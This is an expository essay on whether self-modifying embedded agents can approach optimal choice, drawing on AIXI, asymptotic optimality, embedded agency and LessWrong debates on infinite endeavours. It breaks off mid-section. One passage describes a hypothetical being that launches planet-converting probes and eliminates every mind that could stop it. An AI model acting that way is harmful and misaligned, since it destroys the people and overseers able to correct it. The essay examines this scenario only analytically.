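# Whether optimality can be approached for agents embedded in a world that they themselves change

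## What it means to act optimally, from outside the world and from inside it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. It acts optimally when no other available course of action would have served its goal better. The mathematics of optimal action mostly treats the agent as if it were outside its world, like a chess player looking at a board. The player sees the position and makes moves, but nothing that happens on the board changes how the player thinks.

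Real agents act from inside the world. A robot's processor sits in the same room as the objects the robot moves, and food, sleep and study alter a person's brain. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, so its actions can change its own workings. It can extend its abilities by learning, making tools or rewriting its own program, and each extension gives it new options. Some writers conclude that such an agent never comes close to optimal choice, because its options grow faster than it can search them. They may be right, but their notion of optimality comes from the theory of agents whose abilities stay fixed.

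### Policies, values and regret

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) build a proof around a toy world in which an agent presses one of two buttons, up or down, at every step. Up gives half a point and down gives nothing. This example is enough to define the terms used here.

The history is the record of everything the agent has pressed and received so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. "Always up" is a policy, and so is "up on odd steps, down on even ones". The value of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from a given history onward if it follows that policy. An endless sum of rewards may have no finite total, so theorists usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, applied once for each step of delay. For a policy π in a world μ after the history h up to step t, the value is

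$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k\right]$$

where r with the index k is the reward at step k and 𝔼 stands for the average over whatever chance the world or the policy contains. The factor in front only sets the scale: a steady reward of one half then has a value of one half. With γ at 0.9, "always up" has a value of 0.5, "always down" has a value of 0, and alternating between the two, up first, has a value of about 0.26.

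The optimal policy is the one that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^{*}_{\mu} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)$$

The operator "arg max" returns the policy with the highest score, not the score itself. Here it returns "always up". If the agent knows its world completely, has finitely many actions and observations, and lives for a finite time, it can in principle find the best policy by checking every possible one. Hutter (2003) remarks in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that assuming a completely known world makes the whole problem trivial.

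Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best option in a stated comparison set. It is the value of that option minus the value the agent obtained. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) compares the agent with all policies and counts undiscounted reward. In 100 steps, "always up" collects 50 points and the alternating policy collects 25, so the alternating agent has a regret of 25. Regret depends on the comparison set, and if the set contained only "always down", the same agent would have no regret.

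An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the optimal value, both measured from its current history, goes to zero over time. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish a strong form, where the gap itself goes to zero, from a weak form, where its running average does. Leike examines eight notions of optimality for an agent that must learn about an unknown world, and finds that only asymptotic optimality is nontrivial, achievable, and independent of the agent's starting assumptions.

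Regret and asymptotic optimality can disagree completely. Leike repeats an example of Hutter's in which the agent's first move sends it either to a "heaven" that gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever or to a "hell" that gives 0 for ever, with nothing beforehand to tell the two moves apart. An agent that picks the wrong move adds one point of regret at every step, yet it is asymptotically optimal. Every policy receives nothing in hell, so the best value from the agent's current history is zero, and the agent attains it. Lattimore and Hutter note this oddity in their definition and think it unavoidable for agents that learn in worlds with traps, since a stricter definition would require the agent to know about the trap before it could learn of it. Still, the definition does not count what the agent has already lost, and an agent that can alter its own abilities can lose a lot.

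### The agent outside: Alexei and AIXI

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the outside view with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pictures. He is smart enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. The paper calls agents like him dualistic.

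The best-known mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter designed. Hutter models the agent and the world as two separate computing machines that pass symbols to each other along shared tapes. Each machine has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write. If the agent knew the world machine, it could compute the best policy. It does not, so AIXI uses a prediction method instead.

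That method is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It keeps every computable hypothesis that fits the data so far and favors shorter programs, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra binary digit in its program. The method needs little data. Leike gives a bound showing that if a program of n digits generates an endless sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1.4 × n wrong predictions over the whole sequence. However, nobody can run it, because no computer program can carry out the weighing exactly.

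AIXI plans with these weights. Demski and Garrabrant write its choice at step k, for an agent that lives until step m, as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all world-programs q that, when run on a universal computer U, would respond to the agent's actions (a) with the given observations (o) and rewards (r). It weights each program by its length ℓ. The bracketed term is the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over the possible observations and rewards and select the best action at each remaining step.

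AIXI is optimal in the sense that it obtains the highest expected reward if the world is drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, though Demski and Garrabrant note that this is close to AIXI's definition. Its hypotheses cover only worlds that a program can compute, or at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself cannot be computed or approximated in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that in a world with two such agents, neither agent's hypotheses include the true world.

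The separation between AIXI and its environment also protects its decision rule. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI's policy as fixed, meaning that no event in the world can overwrite it, although its actions still depend on what it observes.

### The agent inside: Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is playing real life. She differs from Alexei in four connected ways. She has no clean channels between herself and her surroundings. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold even one complete model of it in her mind. She can reason about and improve herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

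The arg max needs a function from actions to outcomes. Alexei has such a function, but Emmy doesn't, because she is part of her world and her action is one more fact about it. She takes only one action, so she has to construct what would have followed from the others, and there is no agreed rule for doing that.

A small puzzle shows why this matters. Emmy can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and she cares only about the money. Suppose she runs a program that looks for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger, she takes the five. Otherwise she takes the ten. Now consider the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the program found a proof of this sentence, Emmy would take the five and get five dollars, so the first half would be true. The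 second half would also be true, because she would not have taken the ten, and in ordinary logic an if-sentence with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies here. It says that if a system can prove that a proof of some sentence would make the sentence true, then it can prove the sentence. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof, and Emmy takes the five.

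Using probabilities does not solve the problem in any simple way. An agent that is certain it will not take the ten has to divide by zero to calculate the payoff it should expect from taking it. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally helps in many cases, though doing something as a random lapse can have different results from doing it out of settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant grant that people take the ten without difficulty. The puzzle therefore shows a gap in the theory of choice but gives no reason to think that embedded agents must choose badly.

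Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct repair. They let AIXI predict its own actions with the same method it uses for everything else, and placed it in a very simple world that repeats back whatever the agent does. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability the predictor assigns to this rule holding never settles near one. The result is limited because a hostile opponent picks those sequences, and whether the agent's own choices would ever produce one is an open question. A small correction, rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one, also fixes the problem in worlds without chance. Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about a variant that uses an idealised device called a reflective oracle, which allows the agent to belong to its own class of hypotheses. But that variant still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would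 treat repeated self-improvement.

Emmy's options also change, which is a separate difficulty. Alexei's controller has the same buttons on the last day as on the first, and the arg max runs over every way of pressing them. What Emmy can do next year depends on what she learns, builds or does to herself this year. Her option set is everything she could do at a given time with the abilities she has then. An outside observer might list everything she could ever become able to do and take the arg max over that list, but Emmy can't. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so her earlier self did not know enough to settle everything in advance. The list would also contain policies too large for any mind of her size to carry out. One answer is to compare her only with the programs that her own hardware can run, a standard called bounded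 optimality.

### Three things that "never optimal" can mean

When somebody says that an embedded agent never reaches optimality, the complaint may be any of these:

- (a) No best option exists, because another option beats each one.
- (b) A best option exists at each time, but the agent's gap to it does not shrink.
- (c) The standard changes with the agent, so that "close to optimal" has no fixed meaning.

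The button machine can show all three if we add a control called "build", which gives no points on the step it is used but permanently adds a new button to the panel. The first new button gives 3/4 of a point, the next 7/8, the next 15/16, and so on. With γ at 0.9, pressing up for ever has a value of 0.5. Building once and then pressing the new button for ever has a value of 0.675. Building twice before settling on the newest button raises the value to about 0.709, but building three times lowers it to about 0.683. The best plan is therefore to build twice and stop, so the problem has an optimum even though the option set can grow for ever.

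If each new button instead gives twice the reward of the last, every further round of building multiplies the plan's value by 1.8 (2 times the discount factor of 0.9). One more round is always better, so an agent that always chooses the better plan builds forever and earns nothing. This is claim (a), and it holds here because the rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related trap, in which agents that trust their future selves without reason put a task off forever because they can always do it later.

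The standard theory excludes such cases by assumption. Lattimore and Hutter allow finitely many actions and observations, keep rewards between 0 and 1, and use discount weights with a finite sum. Under those conditions, an optimal policy always exists. Leike makes very similar assumptions for worlds that involve chance, and warns that even defining an optimal action is no longer straightforward when rewards are unbounded. Anyone who asserts (a) of embedded agents therefore needs to say which condition fails and how badly. Suppose an agent names a whole number n and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n. No number is best, but any number above a hundred brings the reward within a hundredth of its upper limit, and hardly anyone would call that a failure to approach optimality. If the reward is n instead, it has no upper limit for the agent to approach.

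Claim (b) can hold without any growth. We can add a hidden reward to the two original buttons: from some step on, an unbroken run of presses on down unlocks a full point for every later press on down. Lattimore and Hutter tie the length of the run to the discount. With γ at 0.9, it is three presses, and the third already pays, so holding down from that step is worth 0.81. An agent that never presses down three times in a row receives exactly the payments it would receive without the hidden reward. Its value is at most 0.5, so it stays at least 0.31 short for as long as it lives. For other discounts, their construction guarantees a gap of at least a quarter. The obstacle is ignorance, which Alexei faces as much as Emmy does. To support a conclusion about embedded agents in particular, an argument for (b) has to show that being part of the world makes the gap harder to close.

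Claim (c) is the hardest to pin down, and it may be the one that embeddedness adds. In the first version of the growing machine, the agent that never builds and keeps pressing up is optimal given the buttons it has, but it falls short by about 0.21 when compared with what it could have become. Both judgments are correct because they use different comparison sets. The hell example depended on a similar choice between what is still possible and what was once possible.

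Whether an agent is getting closer to optimal also depends on whether one compares its reward with the best available reward by subtraction or by division. Suppose the best available reward rises from 2 to 4, 8 and then 16 as the agent's abilities grow. If the agent always obtains half of the best, its shortfall doubles each time while its share stays the same. If it always ends up one point below the best, its shortfall stays constant while its share climbs towards 100 per cent. In a world with fixed rules this hardly matters, because one can set the scale at the start. Leike notes that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which policies are optimal. But no single scale is enough when the range of possible rewards expands with the agent.

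Emmy may also change what she wants. Demski and Garrabrant ask how she can be sure that improving herself will not alter her original goals in ways she would not welcome. If it does, her later conduct has one value by the old goals and another by the new ones. The formula for value takes the rewards as given, so it provides no way to choose between the two.

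## The argument that a growing mind meets a growing world

The button machine can grow forever and still have a best plan, because its rules fix in advance the reward from every new button. Kaarel, a writer on AI alignment who posts on the forum LessWrong as kaarelh, thinks that real minds are in a different position. He made this point in a footnote to a comment, in a discussion that Ivan Vendrov had started about coherent agents, whose choices all fit one consistent set of preferences. Vendrov asked whether such agents, if they also keep their goals stable, would lose out to searches that simply pursue novelty. He took Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's work on "novelty search" to imply that they would. Another commenter replied that a coherent agent would pursue novelty too, because learning is useful for almost any goal, and that the goal-directed searches in Lehman and Stanley's work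 did badly because they could not plan ahead.

Kaarel thought the discussion had conflated two questions. He agrees that competent agents commonly resist attempts on their lives, look for resources and try to become smarter, but he does not think it follows that they become coherent or settle on stable goals. People who expect them to may be picturing a growing mind in a fixed world. In his view, the world grows along with the mind and is approximately equal to it. Humanity has many deep projects now and would later have others that nobody can yet imagine. Its options would keep increasing, plausibly with no single direction overall. He describes this argument as brief and vague.

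The idea that the world is approximately equal to the mind is the strangest part of the argument, but Kaarel's other writing suggests a way to read it. People or evolution had to invent almost every object in a furnished room. Physicists study lasers, electric circuits and quantum computers, which did not exist until somebody built them. Kaarel expects the things that interest us to become less natural over time. If so, a mind adds to what there is to learn as it learns more.

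### What makes an endeavour infinite

The fuller case is in a series of notes that Kaarel began to publish in March 2025. He planned twenty-four and started with eight, which combine bold titles with frequent admissions of doubt. They rely on the notion of an infinite endeavour, for which he offers several definitions without being fully satisfied with any. The main ones are:

- Nothing that anyone could achieve in a finite time comes anywhere near to resolving the matter.
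- After any finite amount of progress, more progress lies ahead than behind.
- No finite method for pursuing the endeavour is even roughly satisfactory.

Proving a typical conjecture, building a particular house and discovering special relativity are finite problems. Kaarel considers mathematics as a whole an infinite problem, along with writing novels, being funny and cooking mushroom pies.

He also gives a picture. Suppose that making progress means collecting pieces, that piece number k has a mass m reflecting how much it matters, and that by any date one can have collected only finitely many. The endeavour is infinite if the masses have no finite total:

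$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} m_k = \infty$$

An endless supply of pieces is not enough for this. If the masses are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they add up to 2, and the first ten pieces make up about 1.998 of that. Kaarel explicitly excludes endeavours of this kind, where one can get as close to finishing as one likes. But if every piece has a mass of 1, even ten million pieces are a negligible share of the whole.

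A third case lies between these two. If the masses are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the pieces shrink towards zero, but their total is still infinite. Kaarel remarks that an infinite endeavour should present endlessly many challenges of at least some constant size, if one may merge small pieces into a single challenge. Here the third and fourth pieces together come to more than a half, as do the fifth to the eighth, the ninth to the sixteenth, and so on. But each of these challenges contains twice as many pieces as the one before. Somebody who collects one piece a day has a total of about 7.5 after a thousand days and only about 14.4 after a million. An endeavour can therefore be infinite in Kaarel's sense while the rate of progress on it falls towards zero.

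Kaarel tests his second definition on a dull example. You wake each morning in a locked room with a button, and you get one unit of utility for each day on which you press it. You can't make an art of pressing it or think about it in any depth. There are always more presses to come than you have already made, so under this definition the task is an infinite endeavour. Kaarel does not want that result, because the task involves almost no novelty or challenge. He considers counting only genuine novelty as progress, but is still dissatisfied and turns to the third definition. Under that one the task is finite, since "press the button every morning" is a complete method. He adds that there is no need to check separately for methods of finding methods. If no satisfactory method exists, there can be no finite recipe for finding one, since following the recipe would produce such a method.

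The person in the room is also acting optimally. Pressing every morning gets all the available reward, so no other policy does better, even though infinitely many presses always remain. Optimality depends on how a policy compares with other policies, not on how much of the total work is complete. So if Kaarel's argument supports a conclusion about optimality, it does so through the third definition, which concerns methods.

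One commenter reversed the example by imagining a mind that must prove a new theorem every time it sees the symbol "0". Many boring tasks would be infinite endeavours for such a mind, so whether an endeavour is infinite depends on the mind pursuing it as well as on the task.

### From mathematics to thinking and technology

Kaarel argues that mathematics, thinking and technology are either all infinite or all finite. In *infinitude spreads*, one of the notes, he gives three rules for getting from one infinite endeavour to another:

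- If an endeavour is infinite, so is the question of how to pursue it.
- If E is infinite, and a solution of F would cheaply give a solution of E, then F is infinite too, provided that the link between them is "faithful".
- Anything that makes up a fairly large part of an infinite endeavour is infinite.

The word "faithful" excludes cases like a project that combines mathematics and tic-tac-toe and gives half the credit for each. Anyone who finished that project would have finished mathematics, but half the credit is easy to earn by solving tic-tac-toe alone.

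Kaarel then argues from mathematics to thinking to technology and back to mathematics. If mathematics is infinite, he argues, so is the question of how to do it. Mathematicians get further largely by acquiring concepts, such as the vector space, and ideas for proofs. These are both results and tools for getting more results, so an endless supply of things to understand suggests an endless supply of ways to work. He extends this to thinking in general because mathematical thinking is so much like other thinking that he would find it bizarre if only the mathematical kind had endless room for improvement. Asking how to think largely means asking which tools of thought to make and use, and these tools are a kind of technology, so he concludes that technology is infinite too. Technology leads back to mathematics because engineers rely on mathematics throughout and because mathematical objects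 resemble devices. One can think of the real numbers, like a laptop, in terms of how they are constructed or what one does with them.

The loop shows at most that these endeavours are either all finite or all infinite. Every step could be correct even if all of them were finite, so a separate argument has to show that one is infinite. Kaarel asserts that mathematics is, and says that he gives little justification. He relies on the impression, which someone could get from mathematics today or in 1900, that far more of importance remains than mathematicians have found, and he thinks that this will always be so. The impression is reasonable, but it comes from an early part of the history of mathematics, and a subject with a very large finite total would look the same at this stage.

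The rules are also imprecise. In *infinitude spreads*, Kaarel allows that the rule about how to pursue an endeavour may only usually hold, and that its truth depends on a way of measuring progress that he has not specified. He is unsure what "faithful" should mean, and mainly requires that it make the rule true. This protects the rule from counterexamples but makes it hard to use, because one must already know whether infinitude spreads across a link to know whether the link is faithful. He sketches some independent definitions, for example that anyone who has solved at least a third of F could solve some fixed share of E with little effort, but he suspects that this one is too strong.

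Kaarel points out that, under the third definition of an infinite endeavour, the step from mathematics to the question of how to do it is true by definition. But this definition makes the starting assertion much stronger, because it now means that no finite method of doing mathematics is satisfactory. A finite method can prove every provable theorem by going through all strings of symbols in order and checking whether each one is a valid proof, but it is hopelessly slow. "Satisfactory" must therefore include speed, and the assertion must be that, for any fixed method, another does mathematics much faster or much better, which Kaarel's loop does not establish.

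### A history without a final stage

In *thinking (ever better) will continue*, Kaarel applies the idea to history. He thinks it would be profoundly weird if humanity reflected for a long period, perhaps 100,000 years, largely settled questions such as ethics, and then carried out and enjoyed the results, as some people imagine. Interesting problems will probably never run out, and one can always think much better. Thinking is also most of what advanced minds would do and enjoy, so no separate period of enjoyment would follow.

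Kaarel accepts that thinking could end, for example if an asteroid struck or unintelligent self-replicating machines consumed the planet, and a footnote restricts his claim to the time before the heat death of the universe or some similar limit. He also finds it plausible that a burst of growth in energy use or computation would give way to a long era of slower growth, and doesn't think it far-fetched that intelligence would do something similar. Still, he guesses that more than ten billion years' worth of thinking, at the 2024 rate, will happen before thinking ends. In a comment, he gives his general picture of thinking a probability of about 0.93, and he would count it as correct even if it held only for some long but limited stretch of future thinking.

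This picture conflicts with the usual image of approaching an optimum, a path that converges to a point. Kaarel prefers to imagine a blob of understanding that expands through a space of extremely many dimensions. The mind firmly grasps the things deep inside the blob and is still confused about those near the surface. Only about 3 per cent of a three-dimensional ball's volume lies in the outer hundredth of its radius, but in a thousand dimensions more than 99.99 per cent does. If new dimensions keep opening up as the blob expands, most of it always lies near the surface, although any given point ends up deep inside.

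Kaarel presents this mostly as a picture rather than an argument, but it shows where the disagreement lies. The mind in the picture gets closer and closer to answering any fixed list of questions well. It fails to converge only because new questions keep arising.

### The argument in steps

Kaarel does not set out his case as a single proof. Assembled from the notes and comments, it has five premises:

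1. Mathematics is infinite, so what remains to be found always outweighs what mathematicians have found. (Largely asserted.)
2. If an endeavour is infinite, so is the question of how to pursue it. (Argued for mathematics, asserted as a general rule.)
3. Mathematical thinking is so much like other thinking, and methods of thinking are so much like other tools, that they all have endless room for improvement if one of them does. (Argued, mostly by analogy.)
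4. Almost any mind, whatever its values, has reason to go on improving its thinking. (Mostly asserted. Kaarel's short reason is that better thinking helps with almost any project, and he leaves the longer one to later notes.)
5. As a mind improves, its new methods, tools and projects become part of the world it deals with, so its options keep increasing. (Asserted in the footnote and illustrated by examples.)

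The conclusion is that such a mind never nears a ceiling in any rich skill or approaches a fixed final state.

Even if we grant all five premises, the part about ceilings does not follow, because an endless supply of better methods need not bring unlimited improvement. Kaarel suggests that one could think of ideas as multipliers on computing power, since a good idea lets the same machine get further. If each new idea multiplies a mind's effective computing power by 1.1, fifty ideas multiply it by about 117, and it can grow without limit. But if the first idea multiplies it by 1.5, the next by 1.25, the next by 1.125 and so on, it approaches a ceiling of about 2.4 times its original level, however many ideas arrive, even if each is as novel and difficult as the last.

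The third definition would exclude this case, because the first ten ideas are already a nearly perfect method. But under that definition, the claim that mathematics is infinite contains most of the conclusion. Kaarel's argument is therefore either incomplete here or dependent on a first premise he has hardly defended.

The part about a final state has more support, and it resembles complaint (c), that the standard changes with the agent. Kaarel considers letting the measure of progress vary with a mind's current understanding, since what seems important may depend on that understanding. Suppose a mind can see 3 units of worthwhile work and has done 1 of them. Later it can see 30 and has done 10, and later still it can see 300 and has done 100. Each time, it has done a third of what it considers worthwhile, but by the last standard its work at the first date amounts to a third of one per cent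 of the total. Kaarel accepts that, with such a measure, more than an infinitesimal part of a problem could be solved by the standard of the time. The problem would still always look mostly unsolved, and the progress made by any point would look arbitrarily small from some later state of understanding.

### Bounded scores and self-changing artifacts

In another LessWrong comment, kaarelh says he thinks that for basically any rich thinking skill, there is probably no ceiling that a real system could come near, and it is always possible to do very much better. By a rich skill he means, roughly, one whose domain supplies a rich enough set of mathematical questions or relates richly to people. He applies this claim to present-day humans as well as to finite minds in general. People often improve at a skill for a while and then get worse, but he does not think this has anything to do with reaching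 a ceiling in principle.

Kaarel makes an exception for purposes where a bounded score is the appropriate measure of a rich skill. In those cases, he says, one may rightly call optimal performance approachable. He adds that this doesn't feel very relevant, but it is highly relevant to the theory of optimal agents, because the value of a policy in Lattimore and Hutter's setting is a bounded score. Someone could accept everything in Kaarel's notes and still hold that an agent with such a value function can come as close to optimal as you like, though they would have to add that this function measures what the agent really cares about.

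Kaarel also considers the artifact that works out a certain large amount of mathematics fastest among all those that one can specify in at most some number of bits. There are finitely many candidates, so if any of them succeeds, one is the fastest or several tie. He argues that even this winner would not be at a ceiling of mathematical skill, because it would probably soon change a great deal about its own thinking and might go on doing so indefinitely.

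The winner is the best starting design of its size for that target, even though it will become more skilled after the first day. An agent's policy includes any changes the agent will later make to itself, so its skill can change under an optimal policy. Kaarel has a good reason to avoid the word "ceiling" here, but he has not shown that no best choice exists.

### One finite algorithm that finds all the rest

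Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this picture but thought it left out the main thing, which is the learning algorithm itself. There may be endless mathematical concepts to learn, endless strategies for learning them, and further strategies for choosing among those. But in a passage that Kaarel quotes in his reply, Byrnes wrote that a finite and understandable learning algorithm can find all of these, and that the genome builds such an algorithm into the human brain.

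Byrnes expected Kaarel to answer that no single learning algorithm is best, and he was willing to grant it. If a learner has seen A, then B, then C twice in a row, how strongly it should expect C the next time it sees A and B depends on how regular its surroundings are and how bad a mistake would be, so no setting is right everywhere. Byrnes thinks this hardly matters, because a wide range of settings would work. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It became far better than any human, although nobody ever found its ideal settings. He argues that if ideal settings had let it reach the same level in 20 million practice games instead of 40 million, they would only have saved 12 hours of training.

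Kaarel replied that one should ask how quickly a system can prove things, not whether it could prove them eventually. A program that searches through all possible proofs eventually finds every proof, but nobody would call it intelligent. He doubts that evolution, which pretty much failed to invent the wheel, gave newborns the ultimate method for mathematics. People also acquire parts of their learning method after birth, such as language, which is central to human learning. In Kaarel's view, knowing a newborn's learning algorithm would be a bit like knowing the laws of physics, which don't by themselves explain how galaxies, stars and living things arise under them.

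He also conceded that making a synthetic version of a newborn's mind is almost certainly a finite problem, and that such minds could grow up and do important work. He had already considered a more extreme version of this thought in the notes. The present state of the universe plausibly has a finite description, and the universe will plausibly go on to do a lot of mathematics, so one might call that description a finite method for doing mathematics. Kaarel answers that anything that gets very far will keep reinventing its own way of thinking. He would not call such a thing a fixed method, although he admits that this notion needs to be more precise.

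Byrnes and Kaarel disagree less than they seem to. Byrnes is concerned with whether a finite design is enough for enormous ability, which Kaarel doesn't deny. Kaarel asks whether someone who knew the design would understand everything that grows out of it, and Byrnes's examples don't show that they would. Neither question is quite about optimality, but the AlphaZero example bears on it directly. Chess has fixed rules and no result better than a win, so its score is bounded, and Kaarel sets bounded scores aside. In such a game, a learner that needs twice as long ends up playing about as well, a little later.

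Poor settings can do much more harm when abilities build on one another. Suppose one learner doubles its ability every year and another, with worse settings, doubles it every two years. After ten years the slower learner has about 3 per cent of the faster one's ability (32 times the starting level, compared with 1,024 times), and after twenty years about 0.1 per cent. If the worse settings only cause a single delay of one year, and both learners then double every year, the slower one always has half of the faster one's ability. Byrnes is right to treat the settings as unimportant if they cause a one-off delay or if ability eventually levels off. He would be wrong if they affected the rate of growth, and we cannot tell from AlphaZero which of these holds for an open-ended subject like mathematics.

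Another commenter objected that Byrnes had considered only differences in efficiency, when some learners may be unable to form certain ideas at all. A chimpanzee shown all the evidence in the world would still not come up with general relativity. If human minds have limits of this kind, people would have trouble noticing them, because they would have to conceive of an idea before they could find that they did not understand it. This would be a case of complaint (b), a gap to the best option that never shrinks, and it could arise even in a world that did not grow.

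### A game in which the novelty never runs out

A different commenter on Kaarel's notes proposed a game that separates novelty from score. It consists of an endless series of puzzles, numbered from 0, and each puzzle is as novel as the last even to somebody who has solved all the earlier ones. Solving puzzle number i pays 1/2^(i+1) points, so the first puzzle pays a half, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. After n puzzles in order, the player's score is

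$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{2^{\,i+1}} = 1-\frac{1}{2^{\,n}}$$

| Puzzles solved | Score | Points still available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.99902 | 0.00098 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

The remaining novelty is infinite in every row. The commenter guessed that, by Kaarel's definitions, getting the maximum score is an infinite endeavour but getting a decent score is not. A second version of the game awards a single point for solving at least one puzzle. Understanding all the ways to win that version is also an infinite endeavour, but a player who has solved one puzzle gains nothing more by pursuing it.

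Kaarel's text already contains an answer, as the commenter acknowledged in a later edit. Whether an endeavour is infinite depends on how one measures its pieces. Each puzzle has a mass of 1 when measured by novelty, so the total is infinite. When measured by score, the masses are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, and Kaarel excludes this convergent case. He wants to measure progress roughly as mathematicians intuitively do when they call mathematics infinite, and he leaves the exact measure for later.

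This answer saves the definition, but it weakens any conclusion about optimality, because an agent's goals determine which measure matters to it. Another commenter illustrated this with mathematics. The subject looks finite to somebody trying to secure the future in a conflict, because only so much of it is useful, but infinite to somebody who has secured the future and wants to enjoy it.

Discounting produces exactly the same numbers as the halving score. Suppose an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.5 solves one puzzle at every step and receives a full point for each. By the formula for value, the points contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1. Similarly, for any agent with bounded rewards and a fixed discount factor, nearly all the value it can gain, as judged from its first step, comes early, so endless novelty later makes almost no difference.

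Judged from a later day, however, the next puzzle again carries half of the weight. An agent that solves ten puzzles and then stops has obtained 99.9 per cent of the value available at the start, but it gets none of the value available from then on. Asymptotic optimality is measured from the later day. The game is therefore a counterexample to the claim that endless novelty always keeps an agent far from the best total score, but it does not show that an agent will keep up if it starts afresh each day with new puzzles worth full points.

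### If the universe is finite

A mind in a finite universe cannot collect infinitely many pieces of anything. Kaarel anticipates this objection and offers a weaker claim. He calls an endeavour practically infinite if, whatever progress one could make on it in this universe, more of importance would remain than one had worked out. He thinks he could probably retreat further, to the claim that a thousand years of human research would not come close to finishing, but he prefers the bolder version because it seems neater. He also points out in *thinking (ever better) will continue* that the universe has many times turned out to be larger than people thought.

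Changing the claim from "infinite" to "practically infinite" weakens the argument more than he suggests. In an infinite endeavour, the finished share is always vanishingly small. In a practically infinite one, it only has to stay below a half. Suppose mathematics contained 100 units of important work and the universe had enough time and energy for 40 of them. Mathematics would then be practically infinite, but a civilisation that went from 1 unit to 40 would still have made substantial progress, raising its finished share from 1 per cent to 40 per cent.

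The other 60 units also raise the question of what to compare the civilisation with. Nobody in that universe could ever complete them, so they are not among anyone's options. If we compare the civilisation with the best it could have done, then it has done as well as possible once it reaches 40 units. More generally, if physics allows only finitely many distinguishable histories, then any standard that can rank them all ranks at least one highest. Complaint (a), that no best option exists, would then be false.

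The other two complaints could still be true. A civilisation might have no practical way to find its best history, and its idea of what is best might change. The limit might also be too far off to affect any choice its members faced. If the end of thinking is more than ten billion years away, nobody alive now needs to plan for it. In practice, Kaarel's case depends less on whether the universe is infinite than on whether worthwhile improvements in thinking keep coming for as long as anyone is around to use them.

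### What would follow for stable goals

Even if Kaarel is right that an improving mind faces more and more options with no final state in view, the growth of options does not require the mind's goals to change. An agent at the growing button machine can always want only points, and it can rank each new button by how many points it gives. A fixed goal can cover options that do not exist yet, as long as its terms apply to them.

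Kaarel's reasons for doubt concern those terms. In *infinitude spreads*, he includes the nature of valuing among the questions a mind will keep reopening. He also argues that a formal system of ethics would go out of date, because it would have to contain our understanding as well as our values, and our understanding should stay open to new ways of thinking. A doctor's goal of keeping patients alive seems clear now, but if a machine could run a copy of a patient's mind, the doctor would have to decide whether the copy counts as the patient, and the goal may not settle that.

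In a comment about how to decide what to do with one's life, Kaarel takes the same view of his own choices. He expects to face many decisions he would want to think about as they come up, including decisions about whom to become. One example is whether to double his number of neurons by some future method. He would usually not want to make such decisions by any criterion he could state ahead of time.

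An agent could try to protect its goals by refusing to revise the concepts that define them. Kaarel thinks a mind forced to think only with certain fixed ideas would be crippled. If he is right, the agent has to choose between keeping its goals exactly as they are and becoming as capable as it could. But it could hold only a few concepts fixed and revise the rest. How much ability it would lose by doing so is an open question, so the argument does not show that agents with stable goals lose to others, as Vendrov suggested they might.

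The loss would also differ from goal to goal. Kaarel describes a being that would be happy to launch fairly simple probes that turn most planets in the galaxy into diamond, and then to eliminate every mind that could stop them, including itself. It would have no need to think better once it had finished, and no reason to revise what it wanted before then. He considers such values strange and unlikely, and thinks that almost any values would require a mind to keep becoming more capable. This last claim is premise 4, which he has supported only briefly. A goal that a mind can achieve with fixed concepts therefore remains a possible exception to his argument, however fast the options grow.

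## Can search keep up with a growing set of options?

Kaarel argues that a mind's options keep increasing as it improves, but does not say how fast they increase or how fast the mind can search them. Concluding that an embedded agent never comes close to optimal choice requires comparing those two rates. Economists and biologists have built models in which options multiply faster than anyone can examine them. In that case, how much the agent misses depends on what the options are worth, which a count of options does not measure.

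### How options multiply

Options multiply quickly when people make new things by combining old ones. Ten ingredients form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If larger groups also count, ten ingredients form 1,013 combinations and a hundred form more than 10^30.

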